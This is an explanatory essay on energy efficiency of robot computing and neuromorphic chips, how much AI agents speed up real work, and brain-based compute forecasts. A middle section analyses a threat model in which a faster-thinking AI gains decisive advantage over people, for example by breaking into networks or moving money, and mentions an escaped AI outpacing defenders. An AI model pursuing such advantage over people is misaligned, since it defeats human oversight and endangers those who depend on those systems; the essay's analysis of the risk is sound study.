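Engineers have usually regarded motors as the main drain on a robot's battery. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (Gupta, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that 68% of them identified motors as the largest consumer of energy, while 14% identified computing. Most of this research predates robots that carry models with billions of parameters.

Measurements of standing robots don't cleanly separate the power used for computing from the power used by the motors. The 74 watts that Ning and colleagues measured include power for the on-board computer, communications, the circuits that drive the motors and the current that holds the legs in position. The joints' mechanical output was less than half a watt.

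Running a large control model on board would increase the share of a robot's power that goes to computing. Ning and colleagues' robot uses 173 watts while walking. Adding a Jetson Thor running at its full 130 watts to the existing electronics would raise the total to 303 watts, with the Thor using 43%. An Orin at 50 watts would instead use 22% of the total. A walking person's brain uses 20 of the body's 285 watts, or 7%.

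The computer's power use matters even more for a robot that stands at a bench and works with its hands. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, moving one of the G1's arms raised the robot's power use by at most 27 watts above its resting level. With a Thor at full power, the total would be 292 watts, and a 500-watt-hour battery would last 1.7 hours. With a computer that did the same job on the brain's 20 watts, the battery would last 2.7 hours.

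## Hardware modelled on the brain

Engineers design neuromorphic hardware to work like the brain, aiming to get closer to its power consumption of 20 watts. They mainly borrow three features, though few chips combine them all: computing only when a spike arrives, keeping memory beside computation, and doing arithmetic with physical quantities such as electric currents.

### Computing only when a spike arrives

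Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to all of another 1,000, making a million connections. An ordinary chip does a million multiply-and-adds for every pass, even if most of the inputs are zero. If only 5% of the first group spike, a spiking chip does 50,000 operations. Each is an addition, because a spike always counts as 1 and no multiplication is needed.

The energy saving grows with the size of the network. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, energy use rises with the square of the number of neurons in ordinary accelerators, but only in proportion to that number in brains, because the brain's wiring and activity are both sparse.

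Precise values take more time and more spikes, because a single spike signals only yes or no. A neuron that signals a value from 0 to 10 by counting spikes, for example, needs ten time steps and up to ten spikes. If neurons fire often, the energy saving disappears.

Spiking networks are also harder to train. Training normally adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the error, but in a spiking network a small change usually doesn't affect whether a neuron fires. One solution is to train an ordinary network and then convert it. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) did this for Intel's Loihi 2 chip, using neurons that send a message only when their output changes. Training took 3.4 hours and the network scored 0.62 out of 1 for precision, compared with 45.8 hours and 0.37 for Intel's own training method.

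Event cameras apply the same principle to vision. Each pixel responds only when the brightness changes, so a still scene produces almost no data. Riaz explains that these cameras use a fraction of an ordinary camera's power, don't blur fast motion, and work in both bright sunlight and near darkness. But a stationary event camera can't detect stationary objects.

### Keeping memory where the computation happens

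Each Loihi 2 chip has about 120 cores, and each core stores the weights of its own neurons, so only spikes have to travel between cores. This avoids the repeated fetching of weights that makes ordinary chips inefficient when they serve a single user.

However, memory beside the arithmetic takes up a lot of silicon, even on Cerebras' wafer-sized chip. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that logic and memory already fill the whole wafer, so adding more of one leaves less room for the other. Cerebras plans to stack denser memory on top of the wafer two generations from now.

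Some of the silicon is also idle much of the time, because each core holds only its own neurons' weights and does no work while those neurons are silent. A GPU, by contrast, can use the same arithmetic unit for any weight in the network. Programmers have to divide a network among the cores in advance, and a network that doesn't fit needs more chips.

IBM's NorthPole keeps its memory beside its arithmetic circuits but doesn't use spikes. It is a digital chip with 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory. IBM reported in 2023 that the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as an NVIDIA GPU made with similar manufacturing technology. A year later, the company ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. Together, the cards drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens per second, using 0.024 joules per token.

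IBM says NorthPole was 73 times as energy-efficient as the GPU that came closest to it in latency. This comparison probably shows the GPU at its least efficient, since quick responses require small batches, but it is still relevant to robots, which need quick responses.

### Arithmetic in the memory cells

An analogue chip can store a weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. The current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. For example, 0.2 volts across a cell of 5 microsiemens gives 1 microamp, and 0.3 volts across a cell of 2 microsiemens gives 0.6 microamps. If the two cells share a wire, it carries 1.6 microamps, which is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron computes. The chip produces this sum without fetching the weights or multiplying them digitally.

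The result is only approximate because conductances drift over time and electrical noise affects the currents. If the rest of the chip is digital, it also has to convert the inputs to voltages and the summed currents back to numbers. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this conversion has reduced energy savings that could otherwise reach several orders of magnitude, while digital arithmetic has come to need much less energy by using fewer bits. He thinks analogue chips can succeed only if they stay analogue throughout or use signals that take less energy to convert, such as the timing of pulses.

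An analogue chip that IBM described in 2023 fits this account. It reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times an H100's 8-bit peak of 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule. Running a speech recognition network with 45 million weights took more than 140 million memory cells on five chips, and the results were slightly less accurate than those of ordinary software.

### Hala Point and the scale of a brain

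The largest Loihi 2 system is Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in early 2024. Intel says the system has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 chips, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* describes it as a tool for research on brain-based computing at a large scale.

Hala Point can perform 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024). At full power, that is 0.15 trillion per joule. The brain performs an estimated 24 to 240 times as many synaptic operations per joule as Hala Point. An H100 GPU at its 8-bit peak performs 1.4 trillion multiply-and-adds per joule, about ten times Hala Point's figure. Hala Point can therefore save energy only on tasks where it needs far fewer operations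 than a GPU.

The same article gives a much higher figure, 15 trillion operations per joule, for neural networks with many zeros. On such networks, the system does the "equivalent" of 20,000 trillion operations per second, over 50 times its rate of synaptic operations. This rate apparently includes operations that the system skips because of the zeros. If a conventional chip could skip the same zeros, its skipped operations should be counted too.

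The Next Platform calculates that matching a brain with 100 billion neurons would take 87 Hala Points and 226 kilowatts, about 11,000 times the brain's power. Matching the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take 780 to 7,800 systems and 2 to 20 megawatts. These figures are higher because Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 6,000 in the brain.

SpiNNaker 2, from the University of Manchester and the Dresden University of Technology, simulates neurons in software on 152 small general-purpose processors per chip. This lets researchers program almost any kind of neuron, but software needs more energy per operation than a circuit built for one job. The processors communicate without waiting for one another, whereas Loihi 2 finishes all its processing at each time step before starting the next.

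Intel introduced Loihi 2 in 2021. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture that may be neuromorphic, according to *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026).

### Measured gains on whole tasks

Researchers often report only dynamic energy, the extra energy a chip uses while it works, and leave out static power, which the chip draws whenever it is switched on. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) describes a small network for detecting unusual machine sounds. A system with 16 Loihi 2 chips used 126 times less dynamic energy per sound sample than an NVIDIA V100S, but it drew 16 watts of static power. The published figures imply that each sample took about 0.28 milliseconds, so we can estimate the total energy.

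| What is counted | Loihi 2 | V100S | Loihi 2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic energy per sample | 0.043 mJ | 5.35 mJ | 126 times |
| Total energy, projected for a single chip | 0.55 mJ | 9.54 mJ | 17 times |
| Total energy, 16-chip system as tested | 4.6 mJ | 9.54 mJ | 2 times |

The single chip is the fairer comparison, because the network didn't need 16. But the V100S, a data-centre GPU rated at 250 watts, is a poor choice for this job. It drew only 58 watts because the network was too small to use its full capacity.

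Other studies make a more realistic comparison, with NVIDIA's small Jetson computers. In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), a network that removes noise from speech used 1.1 millijoules per time step on Loihi 2 and 36.5 on a Jetson Orin Nano, about 32 times as much. When the Jetson processed ten time steps together, its energy use fell to 3.7 millijoules per step, about three times that of Loihi 2. The Jetson used 32-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, and the researchers acknowledge that a more optimised Jetson version might perform better.

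The way researchers measure power can also favour the neuromorphic chip. The study of converted networks compared the power of the Loihi 2 chip alone with that of the Jetson's whole system-on-chip, because NVIDIA's tool couldn't measure the GPU separately. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch.

*Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) found that batching cut a Jetson's energy per sample by up to 20 times on small spiking networks. When it processed one sample at a time, the Jetson spent most of its time launching jobs on its GPU. A comparison without batching is fair for a robot but would be misleading for a server.

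Loihi 2 has a clearer advantage on networks that resemble brains more closely. In the brain, signals take different amounts of time to arrive, and a spiking network can use these delays to recognise patterns that unfold over time. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) found that adding delays raised energy use about sixfold on a Jetson but only slightly on Loihi 2. This matters only if such networks are the best way to do the job, because a Jetson would usually run a conventional network instead.

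Hardware that uses less energy can still be slower. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compared Loihi 2 with a GPU on a method that represents an image using as few features as possible. Loihi 2 used much less dynamic energy in every setting, but the GPU was faster, by a wide margin in the most detailed settings.

Large language models are the hardest test because they need so much memory. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) ran a 370-million-parameter language model redesigned to avoid matrix multiplication. Preliminary results suggest up to three times the speed and half the energy of similar-sized conventional models on a Jetson. The model used 24 chips. With the same number of parameters per chip, a 50-billion-parameter model would need about 3,200 chips, or nearly three Hala Points.

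These results suggest that neuromorphic chips can save a good deal of energy on small tasks that run continuously, such as monitoring sound. The most defensible estimates are gains of around 2 to 20 times, well below the figures of 100 or more obtained by counting only dynamic energy. Olin-Ammentorp adds that success on MNIST, a 30-year-old set of handwritten digits, is not enough to show that a method will work at the scale of modern AI.

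### A drone flown by a spiking network

In the best-known robot experiment, published in *Science Robotics* in 2024, Guido de Croon's team at Delft University of Technology flew a small drone using an event camera pointed at the floor and a spiking network running on the first version of Loihi.

The network had two parts. The first had five layers and 28,800 neurons, and estimated the drone's own motion from how the floor seemed to move. It learned from real, unlabelled camera recordings. The second part, a single layer, turned these estimates into flight commands. The researchers developed it in a simulator with an evolutionary method, which repeatedly varies the weights and keeps the versions that fly best. The drone could then hover, land and fly sideways, even while turning.

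Loihi ran the network 200 times per second. It drew 0.94 watts when idle and another 7 to 12 milliwatts while running the network. A small embedded GPU ran the same network about 25 times per second and drew 3 watts, including 1 watt of idle power.

The GPU used over a thousand times as much energy per pass as Loihi when only the extra power is counted, and about 25 times as much (120 millijoules against 4.7) when all the power is counted. Even the second comparison is biased towards Loihi, because GPUs are bad at running spiking networks. A conventional network designed for the GPU might have done the job with less energy.

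Saving 2 watts would hardly lengthen the flight, since a drone weighing about a kilogram typically needs 100 watts or more to stay in the air. The higher rate is probably more useful, because it lets the drone correct its course sooner. On an insect-sized drone, which might have less than a watt in total, Loihi's idle power would be the main problem.

The power used for computing would matter more with a very large number of robots. *WRC2026* (魏, 2026) reports that Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 whether the electricity supply could support 1 to 10 billion humanoids with today's computers. If each robot ran a Jetson Thor at its full 130 watts, their computers would need 130 to 1,300 gigawatts, or 1.4% to 14% of the world's present generating capacity. According to the article, brain-inspired chips will enter robots through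 perception and low-level control, the tasks Loihi handled on the drone.

### Living neurons

Some researchers use real neurons instead of copying them. They grow human neurons from stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes, which stimulate the cells and record their spikes. In 2022, a team led by Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported that such cultures could learn to play a simplified version of the video game *Pong*.

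In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) trained cultures to find food in a simulated six-by-six grid. The frequency of electrical pulses signalled whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. Spikes in three regions of the chip stood for turning left, turning right and moving forward, and the most active region determined the move. The culture received regular bursts of pulses after a good move and random stimulation after a bad one.

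The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as pulse frequency and strength, over about 4,000 hours. With the best 1% of settings, the cultures chose the right action 39% of the time in the first episode and 53% in the fifth. Chance would give 33%. Picking the best settings probably inflates this result. With the best 10%, the cultures chose correctly 42% of the time in the fifth episode. The cultures outscored a small artificial network given the same number of attempts, and the network needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. Cortical Labs sells the equipment used in the experiment, so it has an interest in the outcome.

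A culture of 100,000 neurons would use about 23 microwatts at the brain's average of 20 watts for 86 billion neurons. But the equipment that keeps the cells alive and exchanges signals with them drew a median of 22.7 watts per unit, about a million times as much and slightly more than a whole brain. With the best settings, each move took 6 to 12 seconds including the feedback, and used roughly 140 to 270 joules. An untuned pi-0.5 on a Jetson Orin uses about 71 joules to plan 50 movements for two arms.

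Even that leaves out the energy for growing the cells over several months and making the fluid that feeds them. If one unit could support far more neurons for the same power, the total energy use might become competitive. But nobody has yet trained a culture to do anything a tiny conventional program can't.

### What engineers should copy

Olin-Ammentorp thinks brain-inspired research should concentrate on dense, cheap memory and on learning in place, because chip makers are already working hard to make multiplication more efficient. Chips match the brain's energy per word only by batching many users' requests, which a robot or another single-user machine can't do. These machines also need to learn from new experience without expensive retraining. More efficient multiplication wouldn't solve these two problems, but dense memory beside the arithmetic circuits and learning in place would address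 them.

The batching measurements in *Inference for Reasoning Models* support his point about multiplication. When an H100 handled one request at a time, nearly all the energy was the fixed amount each forward pass uses, so even if the arithmetic used no energy, the saving would be less than 1%.

Olin-Ammentorp suggests flash memory, the type in phones and memory cards, because manufacturers can keep adding layers to it. Flash wears out after a limited number of rewrites, but this matters little for general knowledge that rarely changes. More durable memory could hold recent experience. For learning, he points to analogue circuits in which engineers can vary an input and directly measure its effect on the output. The chip then doesn't have to calculate and store the information needed to adjust each weight.

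He accepts that learning in place isn't always desirable. If a public chatbot could change its own parameters, malicious users might undo its safety training. A robot with a damaged sensor has more to gain from learning in place.

Others want to copy much more of the brain. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies* argues that AI's artificial neurons leave out features that may make the brain efficient, such as neurons' varied shapes, their differences from one another and their constant low-level activity. If one biological neuron does the work of many artificial ones, a network that copied it might need far fewer operations, and Olin-Ammentorp's focus on memory would miss the larger saving. But there is still little evidence that these features save energy in a useful machine. The same paper cites an estimate that mimicking the human brain with existing methods would take orders of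 magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year, so copying biological detail in software is impractical.

Naveen Rao, who previously sold an AI chip company to Intel, disagrees for a different reason. He thinks the main waste comes from representing everything as numbers. 최 (2026), in *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’*, describes Rao's start-up, Unconventional AI, which plans to compute directly with the physical behaviour of silicon circuits. Rao compares this to testing a car in a wind tunnel instead of calculating the airflow. The company aims to cut energy use by a factor of 1,000 and raised $475 million within about two months of its founding.

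That factor is a target, and analogue chips have so far delivered much smaller gains. Rao and Olin-Ammentorp both want circuits that stay analogue and avoid energy-intensive conversion to and from digital signals. They differ mainly on whether the arithmetic itself is worth redesigning. For a machine with one user, the present evidence favours Olin-Ammentorp's view, because NorthPole achieved large gains with ordinary digital arithmetic by moving memory next to the computing units. In a data centre with full batches, arithmetic takes a larger share of the energy, so doing it with far less energy could save much more.

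## How fast autonomous agents can get things done

Better chips shorten each response, but an AI agent produces thousands of responses in the course of a job. Between them it runs programs, reads the results and waits for people or other machines. How much sooner the job finishes depends on wall-clock time, which is the time that passes on an ordinary clock between start and finish:

speed-up = time people take / time the agent takes

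If a team needs 30 days for a job and an agent needs 10, the speed-up is 3, no matter how many tokens per second the agent writes.

### Time horizons measure difficulty

This speed-up is different from an agent's time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or in ten hours.

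METR says AI agents are "typically several times faster" than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer steps. Agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary a lot with the company running the model and the software around it.

The practical speed-up is probably smaller. METR's human testers come to each task without knowing the project, so a developer who already knows it would finish sooner. The comparison also leaves out failures. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

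### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. His argument concerned computers, but it applies to any job with a fast part and a slow part. If *p* is the share of time spent on the part that improves, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

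Suppose thinking takes 40 days of a 100-day project and becomes 100 times faster. Those 40 days shrink to about ten hours, but the other 60 days don't change. The project now takes 60.4 days, which is about 1.7 times as fast. The table shows the result for other shares of thinking time and other speedups.

| Share of the project spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
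|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking originally takes up 40% of a project's time, making it instant rather than 10 times faster barely shortens the project, but if thinking takes up 99%, the same change makes the project finish about 11 times sooner.

The formula assumes that the project stays the same, but it may change. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems. A team with fast agents might likewise spend the same 100 days on a more ambitious project.

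### Four kinds of work

The next table applies the formula to four kinds of work. The shares are assumptions chosen for illustration, and real projects vary widely.

| Kind of work | Assumed share spent thinking | Slowest remaining step | Speed-up with thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure software | 90% | Compiling and testing the program | 9.2 |
| Work that needs people to reply | 40% | Waiting for the reply | 1.7 |
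| Laboratory experiments | 20% | Waiting for the experiment to run | 1.2 |
| Physical labour | 5% | Moving and processing materials | 1.05 |

**Pure software** has the fewest outside delays, and adding computers shortens many of them. A thousand short tests can run at once on a thousand machines, but extra machines don't speed up a single ten-minute test.

**Work with people** can go only as fast as they reply. If a job needs five rounds of questions and a manager answers once a day, the job takes about five days. Gwern suggests in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that an agent could use each wait to plan for the most likely answers. The agent would then have its next step ready when the reply came, but it would still have to wait just as long for the reply.

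**Laboratory experiments** are limited by the speed of chemical and biological processes. Bacterial colonies usually take a night to grow on a plate, so ten rounds of an experiment take at least ten nights if each round depends on the one before. An agent with enough equipment could test many variants in one night, and careful thought might make some rounds unnecessary. Using extra thinking to avoid slow steps can help more than thinking faster. In the 100-day project, if better planning also halved the 60 slow days, the work would be done 3.3 times as fast instead of 1.7 times.

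**Physical labour** has the least to gain from faster computing. Concrete takes about a month to reach its specified strength, and robots' motors and bodies limit how fast they can work. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that even if a robot's computer responded a million times faster, its body couldn't move that fast and its cameras couldn't collect enough light for each image. Adding robots would speed up work that can be divided among them.

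### The port of Bun

One of the largest published speed-ups comes from work done entirely in software. Bun is a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows. Up to four workflows ran at a time, with 16 agents each. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections.

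Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the agents about 33 times as fast. His estimate is an untested guess, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model behind the agents.

The first draft took about two of the port's 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, so writing it instantly would have saved only those two days. None of the draft worked. The agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 16,000 compilation errors. Getting the program to run and pass every test on six combinations of operating system and processor took more than a week.

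Some of the delays came from the shared machine and code rather than from thinking. One slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code interfered with each other's changes, and later the tests used so much disk space that the machine crashed several times. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions.

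Bun was unusually well suited to this approach because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and a suite of more than a million checks could test the result without anyone reading all the code. The tests still missed 19 bugs, which the team has since fixed.

The finished port also took time to reach users. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new version on 17 June, 34 days after Sumner added it to Bun's main code. Willison (2026) checked a copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files inside. On 19 July, however, he noted that Bun's own users could get the new version only as a test release. If a port by engineers had also needed 34 days between completion and first use, the speed-up would be about 9 times measured to first use, compared with 33 times measured to completion.

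### Coding output in a company and on GitHub

In most companies, a developer submits a set of code changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

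By April 2026, the average active developer at the company studied was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

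This is a gain in throughput, but latency appears to have got worse. AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from first change to completion than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company kept up mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses many kinds of fault.

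AI code review may not remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, looked for a link between using AI for review and having trouble with the number of reviews. It concludes that the results don't support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem. The evidence is weak, because the interviews suggest that people with too many reviews are more likely to turn to AI.

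A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured gains from lines of code through to published software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool, including agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as their matches. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes (commits) and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

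Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. For a single stage that gives equal weight to both, an assumption made here for illustration, that value implies:

output = ((code⁻³ + effort⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

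If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code raises it to only 1.26.

Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work, since each one could contain more improvements than before. But Demirer and colleagues also found that in four app marketplaces, total use of new apps didn't rise even though developers were publishing more of them. The apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use.

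These results are compatible with the speed of the Bun port. Sumner could rely on automatic tests for most of the checking, but the company needed people to review changes, and new apps also need people to want them. A 33-fold speed-up is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a typical organisation can work with agents.

### From speed to advantage

Some people worry that AI could gain a decisive advantage over people by being faster, even if it were no more intelligent. The argument, much of which appears in Gwern's essay, runs roughly as follows:

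1. No law of nature makes human thought a speed limit, so a machine with human-level abilities could think much faster than a person.
2. If it thinks 100 times faster, it gets nearly two years of thought for every week that people take to respond. It can act, see what happens and change its plan many times before they make their next move.
3. Speed can make up for a lack of intelligence or strength.
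4. The faster side can therefore keep winning, and can use each gain to obtain the next.

Gwern describes a robot hand that uses a high-speed camera to play rock-paper-scissors. It detects which shape the person is making and forms the winning one just in time, so it can win every round without any strategy. In the video game *StarCraft*, programs such as AlphaStar can win by controlling their units faster than any person could, so researchers slow them down. Even a virus, which has no intelligence, can reproduce too fast for its victims to respond.

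In all three examples, the faster side sees the result of its move almost immediately. Outside games, it often has to wait as long as anyone else for results. The commenter who discussed robots argues that the physical world would limit research and development at speed-ups far below a millionfold. In the laboratory example above, thinking 100 times faster made the project only 1.2 times faster. The argument that faster thinking gives an advantage is stronger for things an AI can do entirely on computers, such as breaking into networks or moving money.

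### Errors and the cost of copies

An agent that makes mistakes faster doesn't necessarily finish sooner. Suppose a person needs five hours for a task. An agent does it in one hour, someone spends an hour checking the result, and if it's wrong, the person does the task from scratch. With a 50% success rate, the average time is:

1 + 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 hours

That is a speed-up of only 1.1. Making the agent 100 times faster would increase it to 1.4, while raising the success rate to 98% would increase it to 2.4. According to METR (2026), some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating, especially if mistakes are costly and hard to detect. METR also warns that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure could take people longer to fix.

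Errors also compound over a long job, because later work builds on earlier mistakes. The agents that ported Bun still made useful progress for 11 days, though they had tests, other agents and an engineer to catch their mistakes. One commenter on Erdil's post had thought extra speed had no value at the time because models would go badly wrong within minutes anyway, but that is now out of date.

Running many copies of an agent can also get a job done sooner, but only if the work can be divided among them. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or agents could do one each. Copies help less with fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals the next problem.

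Copies also cost money. The Bun port used about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's list prices. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $900,000, so the agents were much cheaper if Sumner's guess is right. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

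Agents can also run out of useful ideas. The Decoder describes a test in which METR asked six AI models to speed up a program that people had already optimised heavily. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that human work became better value once an agent had spent between nothing and $3,300, depending on the model. A larger budget for more copies wouldn't have helped much on that task.

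### Contests that reward speed

Small time advantages matter most when whoever acts first wins and the action has an immediate effect. High-frequency trading is an example, but firms there compete mostly against other machines and can win only the trades on offer. Exchanges can also change the rules, and some delay incoming orders by a fraction of a millisecond to make tiny differences in speed matter less.

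To gain a decisive advantage over people in general, an agent would need a contest with a much bigger prize, such as control of the computer networks that a country depends on. Speed could matter a great deal there, because an attacker might do serious damage before anyone noticed. However, speed isn't the only thing that matters, even in trading and games. Gwern accepts that a somewhat more intelligent controller can make up for a lot of lost speed.

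People could also use fast AI systems to defend themselves. The commenter on Erdil's post expected defenders to run their models on special chips, far faster than an escaped AI could run on ordinary chips. Another participant replied that this works only if the defending systems are really trying to protect people, can understand the attack and have enough freedom to act. It is difficult to give them that freedom safely. If a person has to approve every step, the defence is only as fast as that person, but without that approval, people have to trust an AI to act before anyone can check what it is doing.

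## What the brain's efficiency implies for AI capability

How much a fast agent can achieve also depends on how capable it is, and people often use the brain to predict that. Some forecasters use the brain's computation to estimate how much computing a machine will need. Others argue that because a brain runs on 20 watts, human-level AI could eventually run on modest hardware and might arrive suddenly. Some people also expect electricity to limit how much work machines can do, because chips are less energy-efficient than brains.

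### Cotra's biological anchors

In 1988, Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind, which Yudkowsky retells in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers had reached that speed by then, but no one had built human-level AI.

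Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but not to train one. Cotra (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, addressed training in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Transformative AI (TAI) is a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it.

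To answer the first question, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
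| Medium-horizon network | The same, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

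The three network anchors have the most weight. They use this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

A second of experience is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra assumed that a model would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Training on 10¹⁴ examples would take 10³⁰ FLOP if one second of experience were enough to judge each example, and 10³⁷ FLOP if it took four months (10⁷ seconds). Cotra considered the length of the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

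For the second question, she assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

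### Passing the lifetime total

The lifetime anchor starts from a simple calculation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central estimate from Open Philanthropy's investigation, a brain's computation over its first 30 years or so is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

*Simplified bio anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which gives 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cotra didn't expect a machine to learn as much with so little computation. She raised the total about a thousandfold, partly because models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. She also cited a comparison in which human-made products cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. After she ruled out the lowest values, the median was 10²⁸.

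Even then, she gave this anchor only 5% of the weight. In 2019, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million, and DeepMind had already used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, its *StarCraft* program. She reasoned that if a lifetime's computation were enough, some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already.

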